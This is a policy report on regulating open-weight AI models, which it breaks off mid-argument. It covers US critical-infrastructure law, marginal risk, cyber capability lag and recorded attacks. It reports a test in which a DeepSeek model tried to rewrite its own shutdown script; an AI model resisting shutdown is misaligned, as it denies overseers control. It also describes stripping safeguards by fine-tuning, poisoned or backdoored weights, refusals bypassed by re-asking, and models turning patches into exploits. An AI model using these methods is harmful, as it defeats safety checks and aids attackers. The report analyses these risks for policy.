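# Open-weight AI models in regulation: critical infrastructure or general-purpose tools

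## What are open-weight models, and what are the two ways of regulating them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and change. Its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, on the internet. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API).

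Governments can regulate open-weight models in two ways. The first borrows from the rules for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supply, whose loss would seriously harm a society. It places duties on the model's developer, regardless of how people later use the model. The second treats the model as a general-purpose tool and regulates particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis.

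Most of the strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked first on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), and Amazon's Ergo ranked first among American models two days after its weights came out. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also lists Z.AI's GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have published weights too.

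The question became urgent in 2026 because open models had come within months of the best closed ones and some had become useful for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. By then Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), while an industry letter opposed early restrictions.

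### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model turns text into text through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the output is good. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to them as the part of openness that matters most for governance. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which at one byte each would fill three terabytes, far too much for a laptop. Much smaller open models run on personal devices. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with one that fits on a phone and needs no signal.

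Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which adjusts its weights to fit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of that. One common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A skilled developer can do this on a single server for all but the largest models.

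A customer of a closed service depends entirely on the provider. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody can switch off a published model for everyone who has downloaded it. Someone with a copy can keep the same version indefinitely, run it offline and use it without sending private data to another company. They can also examine the model's internal activity, which some safety research requires, and fine-tune it for any purpose. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but only on the provider's machines and terms.

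People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has released. Open-source software comes with the code anyone needs to rebuild the program. The equivalent for AI would include the training code and enough detail about the training data for someone else to reproduce the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for this detail about the data, but Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied it. A Swiss public consortium did release its model's weights, data and training code together, but Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open models, describes that level of openness as uncommon.

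Licences also vary. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, while Meta's Llama licences forbid some uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such prohibitions achieve much, citing allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. Whether people can get the weights therefore matters more to the arguments over risk than what the licence permits.

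### From publisher to user

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful example. The company opened it to paying customers on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on launch day. It released them on schedule. For those twelve days, Moonshot could monitor requests, add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, as the developer of any closed model can.

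Publishing the weights let other companies run the model, which may have been much of the attraction. When Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and within three days it stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond Moonshot's machines.

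The next link is the host. Some hosts, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, store files for download. Others are cloud companies that run the model and sell access to it. If a software firm then fine-tunes Kimi on contracts, that firm is the modifier. A law practice that builds the result into its document system is the deployer, and a clerk there who types in questions is the user.

| Actor | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
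|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Requests to its own service; modified versions that others post publicly | The model before release; afterwards, only new versions | Its own service and future releases |
| Download site | What people upload, and how often others download it | Its terms of service | Further downloads from its own site |
| Cloud host | Requests from its customers | The filters around the model, and which version it offers | A customer's access |
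| Modifier | Its own training and tests | The weights, including built-in safeguards | Its own further releases |
| Deployer | How people use its product | The product's purpose, instructions and filters | The product |
| User | The output | The request | Their own use |

The publisher of an open-weight model has almost all of its control before release. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI helped to write, the company first let vetted security partners try GLM 5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through the API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI can issue a corrected version after publication, but nobody has to install it.

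A model of Kimi's size needs hardware that few organisations own, so many customers will rent access from cloud hosts, which can monitor requests and refuse service much as a closed provider can. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026. The figure covers only OpenRouter's traffic, but it shows that a good deal of open-model use passes through identifiable companies.

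Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, then modify, deploy and use it themselves without going through a company.

### What changes once the weights are out

Nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights once they are released. Download sites can delete a file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual misusers. But a motivated person can find a copy that someone else saved or reposted. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them afterwards. Copies also cross borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, treats misuse of open weights as a shared international concern.

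Nobody can routinely monitor how a model is used on private machines either, so the publisher cannot spot patterns of abuse there or trace an incident to a person. It can look for indirect signs, such as modified versions that people post publicly or similar abuse on closed services. Developers can also try to embed identifying signals in a model or its output, though Tse and colleagues judge these harder to sustain once others have the weights. They do not think any of these methods fully replaces direct monitoring.

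People who hold a model's weights can alter its safeguards. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, are part of the provider's hosted service and do not come with the download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test in which the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

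Other safeguards are built into the weights themselves, chiefly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo this training, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken it. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have also failed, in one case after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data withstands modification much better, because anyone modifying the model then has to supply the missing knowledge, but it is not a complete defence.

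Most users will never attempt any of this, and they don't need to, since one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and repost the model for everyone else.

People also use prompts to bypass closed models' safeguards, and customers have used paid fine-tuning services to override them. Thieves could take a closed model's weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The difference is that a closed model's provider can still respond by patching the model for everyone or cutting off the abuser.

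### A power station or a computer

Infrastructure-style duties for AI follow the same reasoning as the regulation of power stations. A power station's operator needs a licence before running it and must meet safety standards, admit inspectors, guard the site and report accidents, whatever the electricity is used for. The law focuses on the operator because a failure at the station can affect everyone on the grid, and because the operator is best placed to prevent one. Similarly, a company that wanted to publish a frontier model, one at or near the highest current capability, would first have to test it for dangerous abilities and might need permission to release it. It would also have to protect the weights from theft before release and report serious incidents afterwards.

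The case for this treatment rests largely on timing. Until a model is released, one company holds it and can test, delay or withhold it, but nobody can do so afterwards. Tse and colleagues stress that release also gives everyone access at once, from hobbyists to well-funded attackers. If many products are built on one base model, a flaw in it can make them all fail together. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the duties would fall on a handful of firms with the money to meet them.

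Computers, by contrast, are regulated mainly by how they are used. Apart from matters such as electrical safety and export controls, nobody needs permission to build, sell or own one. But fraud committed with a computer is still fraud, and software that controls an insulin pump has to meet the rules for medical devices. Use-based rules would treat AI the same way, so an employer who screened job applicants with a model would be liable for discrimination whether the model was open, closed or built in-house.

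The argument for regulating deployers is that they know what a model will be used for, so they can choose suitable safeguards, and they can withdraw the product if it goes wrong. A publisher cannot tell whether a given copy will be used to draft contracts or phishing emails, and skill at finding software flaws helps both the defenders who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. Regulating deployers also leaves researchers and small firms free to study and adapt models without asking permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of such work, including adapting models to minority languages and to medical note-taking.

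Supporters of open weights also use the word "infrastructure", but in a different sense. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) describes open models as shared infrastructure, a foundation on which anyone can build. This is an argument for broad access, and it does not settle what duties should come with publishing a model.

Published weights fit neither approach well. The best reason to check a model before release is that release can't be undone, but for the same reason the developer can't afterward do much of what an infrastructure operator does from day to day, such as monitoring the system, repairing it and shutting it down in an emergency. Private use is just as much of a problem for regulating models as general-purpose tools. A regulator can inspect a hospital or an employer, but a criminal at home running a model stripped of its safeguards has no product to inspect, and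 the authorities may be able to act only after he has caused harm.

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay by a strong supporter of open weights, accepts that they can create risk. It describes the dispute as being over how serious the risk must be before anyone limits a release, and whether such limits would make people safer or mainly give more power to the biggest laboratories. Critics had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a ban on open-weight models. He replied that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

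Most laws mix the two treatments. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most capable, and separately regulates uses such as hiring. It also exempts open-source developers from some of the model-level duties. That makes it an exception, according to the law firm Cooley, whose *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) points out that many frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight from proprietary models. Some publishers now draw the distinction themselves. A policy that DeepSeek issued on 3 December 2026 requires one approval to put a model on the company's hosted service and a separate one to publish its weights.

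## Do open-weight models meet the legal definition of critical infrastructure?

Under U.S. law, a published weights file is almost certainly not critical infrastructure, but a service that runs the model for many customers might be. Both conclusions follow from a definition Congress wrote in October 2001. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" that are so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

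A virtual asset can qualify as critical infrastructure, so a model isn't excluded for being a file. But the definition only counts damage caused by losing the asset. Most of the worry about open-weight models concerns harm from a working model, for instance when someone uses it to break into a bank, which the definition doesn't cover.

The government organises critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, among them energy, dams, healthcare and information technology. In 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a way to decide whether to add another. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (2021), set this out as five questions, which boil down to four criteria:

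1. The candidate is a coherent collection of assets, systems or networks that performs a common function for the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it could have debilitating effects on security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not fully deal with its risks.
4. The organisations involved need a lasting partnership that goes beyond their existing arrangements.

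A candidate should meet all four criteria, although CISA described the review as a deliberation rather than a formula. None of the criteria concerns whether the industry's product is dangerous to the public when it works.

### From listed assets to functions

Officials first tried to apply the 2001 definition by listing assets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a history written for Congress, this worked poorly. The national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations separately. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in 2021, but CISA itself told auditors that the results were of little use.

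Policy gradually moved towards keeping functions going, such as supplying homes with electricity. In 2019 CISA published 55 "national critical functions" to guide this work. A part becomes less critical to a function as it becomes easier to replace. A grid with spare lines and transformers, for example, can lose some of them without a blackout. This weakens the case for classifying open-weight models as critical infrastructure, because a file with thousands of copies is very easy to replace.

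The older approach survives to some extent at CISA, whose acting director, Nick Andersen, wants the agency to concentrate on the particular systems that adversaries are most likely to attack. He does not include AI among them. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he describes AI as something derived from critical infrastructure, and calls the data centres and communications behind it "probably critical". A 2025 Auburn University brief argues that thirty years of broadening the term "critical infrastructure" have made it less useful for setting priorities.

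### The file, the service and the shared model

If Hugging Face deleted Kimi K3.1 Pro and Moonshot went bankrupt, saved copies would still work. Nobody can recall or destroy them all, so the model file fails the statutory test. A newly published model could be an exception because it may have very few copies, but hardly anyone depends on it yet. Some software also downloads the weights whenever a new server starts, so an outage at the download site could stop a company from adding capacity unless it keeps a local copy.

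A hosted service is different because it can stop working. Its owner can run out of money, and its data centre can lose power or be attacked, as Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates were by Iran in March 2026. Whether the loss would be "debilitating" depends on what customers use the model for and how long they can manage without it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a bank, where a faulty model might send a customer a needless fraud alert, with a water utility, where a faulty control system might cut off the water supply. A service that writes marketing copy for a million firms could therefore be less critical than one that helps to balance a regional power grid.

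Customers who use an open-weight model may be able to switch to another host that runs the same weights, which makes each host less critical than a closed provider of the same size. The information technology sector already includes service providers, so the government could probably treat large hosts as critical without creating a separate critical infrastructure sector for AI. Britain has designated data centres as critical infrastructure.

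The hardest case is when thousands of organisations depend on a few models. If they all reach a closed model through one company, an outage at that company stops them all. No single outage can do that when they run the same open model on their own machines, but they still share any faults the model has.

### A hospital on the day the publisher shuts down

The company that published an open-weight model could close while a hospital is using the model to summarise patients' records and flag urgent referrals.

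If the hospital sends its requests to the publisher's own service, the tool stops working. Staff go back to reading referrals themselves and the queue grows. The hospital can look for a cloud company that runs the same weights. Much of the earlier testing should carry over, but the hospital still needs a contract, a privacy review and a connection to its records system. That might take weeks, or only hours if someone prepared for it. If the model were closed, like the two that Anthropic switched off in June 2026, the hospital might have no identical replacement to buy.

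If the hospital runs its own copy, the model works that morning as it did the day before. Problems arise later, when someone discovers a fault and no publisher exists to issue a corrected version. The hospital must also keep the model running itself. Its server can break or ransomware can lock it, and a small hospital may be worse at preventing either than a large cloud company.

A hospital needs a dependable service if it rents the model, or a dependable server if it runs its own copy. Guarding the weights file would not help in either case. Healthcare is already a designated critical infrastructure sector in the United States, so American policy can address both needs as part of keeping a hospital open. The place of use also matters in EU law, which lists critical infrastructure as a setting where AI systems may face stricter rules.

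### One fault in every copy

However, a model can fail without anyone destroying it. If ten thousand organisations run the same weights, a hidden fault in those weights could make many of their systems fail at the same time. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a version of this argument. It cites a warning from the US standards agency NIST about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many sectors rely on one model and so tend to fail in the same way.

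The word "incapacity" is a poor fit for a model that confidently gives wrong answers, because the model is still running. CISA's definition of a national critical function fits better. It refers to "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction", and false statements spreading through medical records would surely count as corruption. A country could therefore suffer serious harm from a shared model while every copy stayed online. Even then, the critical function under CISA's definition is medical care, and the model matters because medical care depends on it.

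How widely a fault spreads depends on where it enters. A fault introduced during training, whether by accident or by someone poisoning the data, reaches everyone who downloads the model and probably many people who use fine-tuned versions. If someone tampers with a copy later, the fault reaches only people who get the model from that source. The publisher can help users detect tampering by posting a checksum, a short code computed from the file, which they can compare with the code for their own copy. A checksum won't reveal a fault that was in the model from the start.

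Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a case of tampering from July 2025, when an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. A syntax error kept the instructions from running. The attacker altered an extension that programmers install, not a model's weights, so the case is evidence that popular distribution channels in general are vulnerable to tampering. Open-weight models also have such channels.

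Everything would fail at once only if something also triggered the fault everywhere. A planted backdoor might respond to a date, or to a phrase in a widely circulated email. Ordinary mistakes would surface at different times, and some organisations would catch them. However, *The Invisible Backbone* cites a review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military which found that people's oversight weakens once an automated system has given them an answer.

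Users of open weights choose when to update, so both bad new versions and fixes for old ones spread more slowly than they would through a closed service. The risk of simultaneous failure is serious enough to plan for, although the evidence for it is limited to a plausible mechanism and a near miss.

### What happened with Log4j

Open-source software has already had a fault of this kind. Log4j is a free component that records what a Java program is doing, and volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it. In December 2021 a flaw became public that let an attacker take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a short piece of text, such as one typed into a login form. CISA officials estimated that the flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices. Many organisations couldn't tell whether they had Log4j, because it was built into products they had bought.

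The volunteers released a fix within days, then more fixes when the first proved incomplete. CISA ordered federal agencies to patch affected systems or disconnect them. The Federal Trade Commission warned companies that failing to act could break the law. A government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would probably stay in use for a decade or longer.

The US government responded with orders and warnings to organisations that ran the software. It did not require Apache to get a licence or seek permission for its next release. The EU has since placed light duties on foundations that support open-source software for commercial use, but these are far less strict than the rules for a chemical plant.

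Log4j is good evidence that governments can take a shared dependence seriously without regulating the publisher as a facility. But Apache could repair Log4j by changing a small amount of code, whereas retraining a model to remove a fault may change its behaviour elsewhere. A hospital using the model would therefore have to test it again, and every fine-tuned version might need its own repair. More importantly, a large part of the case for controlling frontier models is to keep them from criminals. Nobody proposed controlling Log4j's publication for that reason, because a working copy is harmless.

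### Three aims behind one word

People who want governments to treat AI as infrastructure may have different aims. Some want to keep essential systems running, some want officials to supervise a technology they consider dangerous, and others want to stop its owner from denying people access.

| Aim | What people fear | What governments do | Consequence for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against outage | The system stops | Share warnings, plan for failures, help with recovery | More copies and more hosts are useful |
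| Supervision of a dangerous facility | The system injures people or someone misuses it | License, inspect, order a shutdown | Checks before release, and perhaps fewer copies |
| Guaranteed access | The owner refuses service or overcharges | Impose a duty to serve, control prices | Anyone can get the file, but still needs computers to run it |

These aims are easy to confuse because they can all apply to the same company. A nuclear power company, for example, supplies electricity the country needs, runs a hazardous reactor, and may be its customers' only supplier. With open-weight models, the aims conflict. Publishing the weights protects the hospital if the publisher collapses and gives it access that nobody can revoke, but it also makes supervision much harder. Showing that the country depends on AI is therefore not enough to justify licensing publishers. The argument must also show that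 the model is dangerous and that a licence would reduce the danger.

Designation as critical infrastructure serves the first aim in the table, protection against outage. Congress stated in 2001 that disruptions should be rare, brief and limited in area, and that government and companies should work together to achieve this. Each sector has a lead agency that assesses risks, shares information about threats, recommends security measures and helps during incidents. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* adds that members can get security software and help with recovery, often for free. Designation does not require shops and hotels, which are part of the commercial facilities sector, to get a federal licence.

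Strict rules for critical infrastructure come from laws other than the one that defines it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors under its own powers, and the Congressional Research Service traces many of its requirements to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. CISA used to enforce standards to keep terrorists from exploiting chemical plants, but Congress let that programme expire in July 2023. The chemical industry is still a designated sector, and CISA's inspectors stayed on to offer plants voluntary help.

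Designation has some legal effect. In 2022 Congress told CISA to make certain companies in the critical sectors report serious cyber incidents, although the agency was still seeking comments on its proposed rule in early 2026. A sector can also become subject to binding rules after a disaster. The Transportation Security Administration relied on voluntary standards for pipelines for years, then issued mandatory ones after a 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The agency already had the legal power to do this but had chosen not to use it. No law gives a federal agency similar power over a model just because the President adds AI to the list of sectors.

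In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the arrangement that let companies and officials hold confidential meetings. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began in July 2026, and the American Hospital Association (2026) describes its task as giving advice and recommendations. *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion article by a former CISA employee, points out that the new system allows councils on problems that cross several sectors, and suggests AI threats as a possible subject. So the government could bring AI companies together without designating AI as critical infrastructure.

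### The proposal to make AI a sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation still wants the President to designate AI as critical infrastructure. It argues that attackers can exploit AI in ways that existing arrangements were not designed for, that a handful of providers build the models everyone else relies on, and that AI and older infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. For example, a power failure can stop a data centre, and a utility may use AI to run the grid. Companies have good commercial reasons to protect themselves, but they cannot organise a defence across several industries against a hostile state.

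The report has strong evidence of how far AI has spread, but weaker evidence of what would happen without it. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. But the statutory test concerns the effects of losing a system, and an official who drafts emails with a chatbot could presumably write them unaided for a week. The report's examples from military operations and grid management are more relevant to the test.

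The Biden administration declined to make space a critical infrastructure sector in 2024, partly because space systems were already part of so many other sectors. The same could be said of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI should still be designated because existing agencies already regulate the main uses of space, whereas no agency has comparable authority over AI, and because AI faces unusual threats such as poisoned training data. The lack of such an agency is a real gap, but designation would mainly improve coordination. The group therefore separately asks Congress to have a CISA task force audit data centres and develop enforceable security standards with the companies.

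The proposed sector would cover chips, data centres, the services that deliver AI to customers, and model development, including model weights. The report treats those weights as secrets. It notes that they cost billions of dollars to develop and calls for protecting them from theft and from "distillation", in which a rival queries a model repeatedly and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It does not mention weights that developers choose to publish.

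That omission matters because theft is hardly a concern once the weights are freely available. Other threats in the report still apply, including poisoned data, tampered software and attacks on the data centres that host the model. Security standards for those data centres would be useful for both open and closed models. An American start-up that published weights could fall within the report's definition of the sector and might have to report attacks on its own systems. The report does not address whether a designated company could continue publishing weights, or who would be responsible for the copies.

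Former officials expect some form of designation. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure security at the Department of Homeland Security, told CyberScoop that frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector. He also predicted a fight over which agency would take charge. Jessica Maksimov, one of the report's two authors, favours CISA for that role. Bob Kolasky, a co-author of *Load-Bearing* who once ran CISA's risk centre, expects the government to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data centre operators. He warned against simply adding another sector, because the existing 16 work unevenly.

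This kind of partnership requires a company that the government can work with, which for a closed American model is the developer. Chinese companies develop most of the leading open-weight models, and American officials are unlikely to share intelligence with them about threats to American networks. A critical infrastructure sector for AI could readily include the American cloud companies that run Kimi, but probably not Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed it.

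## How much risk does publishing weights add?

Special duties for publishers make sense only if publishing a model makes people less safe. Researchers call this extra danger marginal risk, which is the chance of harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the chance of the same harm if it doesn't.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has a 10% chance of a serious cyberattack next year if a new model stays closed, because criminals already have older open models and ordinary hacking tools. If the developer publishes the weights, the chance rises to 13%. The marginal risk is 3 percentage points, although someone who looked only at the risk after release might attribute all 13 points to the model. If an attack would cost the hospital $20 million, publication adds $600,000 to its expected losses.

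The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If a rival will publish an equally good model four months later regardless, the first release adds only about 1 point, because it brings the extra danger forward by a third of a year. If the hospital's own staff use the model to find and repair weaknesses, and the chance of an attack after release is 9%, then publication has made the hospital safer.

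Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought this way of thinking into the debate over open weights. They borrowed from the methods that computer security specialists use to analyse threats, and set out six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
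3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. It also examined two cases itself, and found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that and nobody had shown that they were using open models successfully. Open models added more risk in the second case, fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and there were already victims.

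Their reassuring conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024. It relied on two assumptions that are now in doubt: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

### How far behind are open models?

The lag between closed and open models is how long a new ability takes to reach people who can use it without a provider's safeguards. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the lag for hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

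AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which it thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months before. The simulated network had no defenders, so attacking a well-protected company would be harder.

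Safeguards barely hindered testing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Others have measured the lag differently. Lee and Barry (2026) used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Raschka used an index of general ability and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched the open model's score. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete.

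| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

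Much of the difference comes from the skill tested. Open models tend to be closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is further behind in hacking because it may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge and programming. A US official has accused its developer, Moonshot, of this kind of distillation. Open models have other weak spots too. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

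The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident, so scores on it may overstate their models' abilities.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

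A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving fast. NIST reported that, on AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. For decisions about hacking, four to seven months is a better estimate of the lag than Raschka's three, because his index doesn't measure hacking ability separately.

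### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Software companies can use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before criminals have an open model that can find them, and they seem to be doing so. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

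A security fix protects people only after they install it. Until then, an attacker can use GLM 5.3 to turn a Firefox security fix into a working exploit. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. One of the paper's attacks was a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit, but a small-time criminal could now afford the technical work.

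The value of a delay varies a great deal. A browser that updates itself can benefit from four months' notice, but a hospital scanner that nobody has updated since it was installed gets nothing from it. Some copies of Log4j will probably stay vulnerable for years. Aspen Digital argues that disclosing flaws and patching them weeks or months later is already too slow against attackers who use AI. If that is right, delaying the next open model for longer won't be enough, and companies need to shorten the time between finding a flaw and updating every machine.

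Any delay is also temporary. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that governments can no longer restrict strong hacking tools to trusted users.

### Testing for the worst case

AISI tested the open models largely as released and thinks it slightly underestimated what they could do. An attacker with the weights can fine-tune a model to be more dangerous, so a developer who wants to know the marginal risk of a release should try the same fine-tuning before publishing the weights.

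OpenAI did so in August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* considers an attacker with strong technical skills and plenty of computing power. The researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They let it browse the web for biology and trained it on security puzzles for hacking. Then they compared it with other open and closed models.

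Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss did slightly better than other open models but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI said that the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This is a better test of an open model than asking it harmful questions and counting refusals, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. It also compares the model with what people already had. Its weakness is that OpenAI wanted to release the model and also judged whether release was safe. The result also depends on the training methods available in 2025. If someone finds a better way to fine-tune gpt-oss in 2027, OpenAI can't take the weights back. The study doesn't establish the safety of much stronger models such as GLM 5.3, whose publishers would need to run their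 own tests.

### What attackers have done so far

By late 2026 there was evidence from real attacks. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published in November, described a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers use programs that let a model plan and carry out a break-in step by step. Security testers originally built these programs to check their clients' defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, writes that one of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

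The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to these programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised API access to models, so criminals can use closed models too. The agency did not say how many attackers used each. If open models disappeared, some attackers would presumably switch to resold access, so the marginal risk is smaller than the total harm from attacks that use open models. It probably isn't zero, because a downloaded model keeps working, while resold access can end when the reseller loses its accounts.

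According to the same report, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

An attack on Taiwan's government in August is harder to interpret. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says the attackers used open-source AI agents. An agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model, so this description alone doesn't show that published weights made any difference.

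Attackers have also used closed models. In late 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which its model Claude did most of the hacking. The company could at least detect the campaign and close the accounts. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that a closed release is safe, and recommended comparing an open release with how well the closed provider's safeguards work in practice.

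### Hacking: who gains more?

An industry letter in July 2026 argued that broad access to AI helps defenders. The argument is somewhat persuasive in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. A company can search its source code for them before selling a product, and it can see its own networks in ways outsiders can't. It can also use an open model privately.

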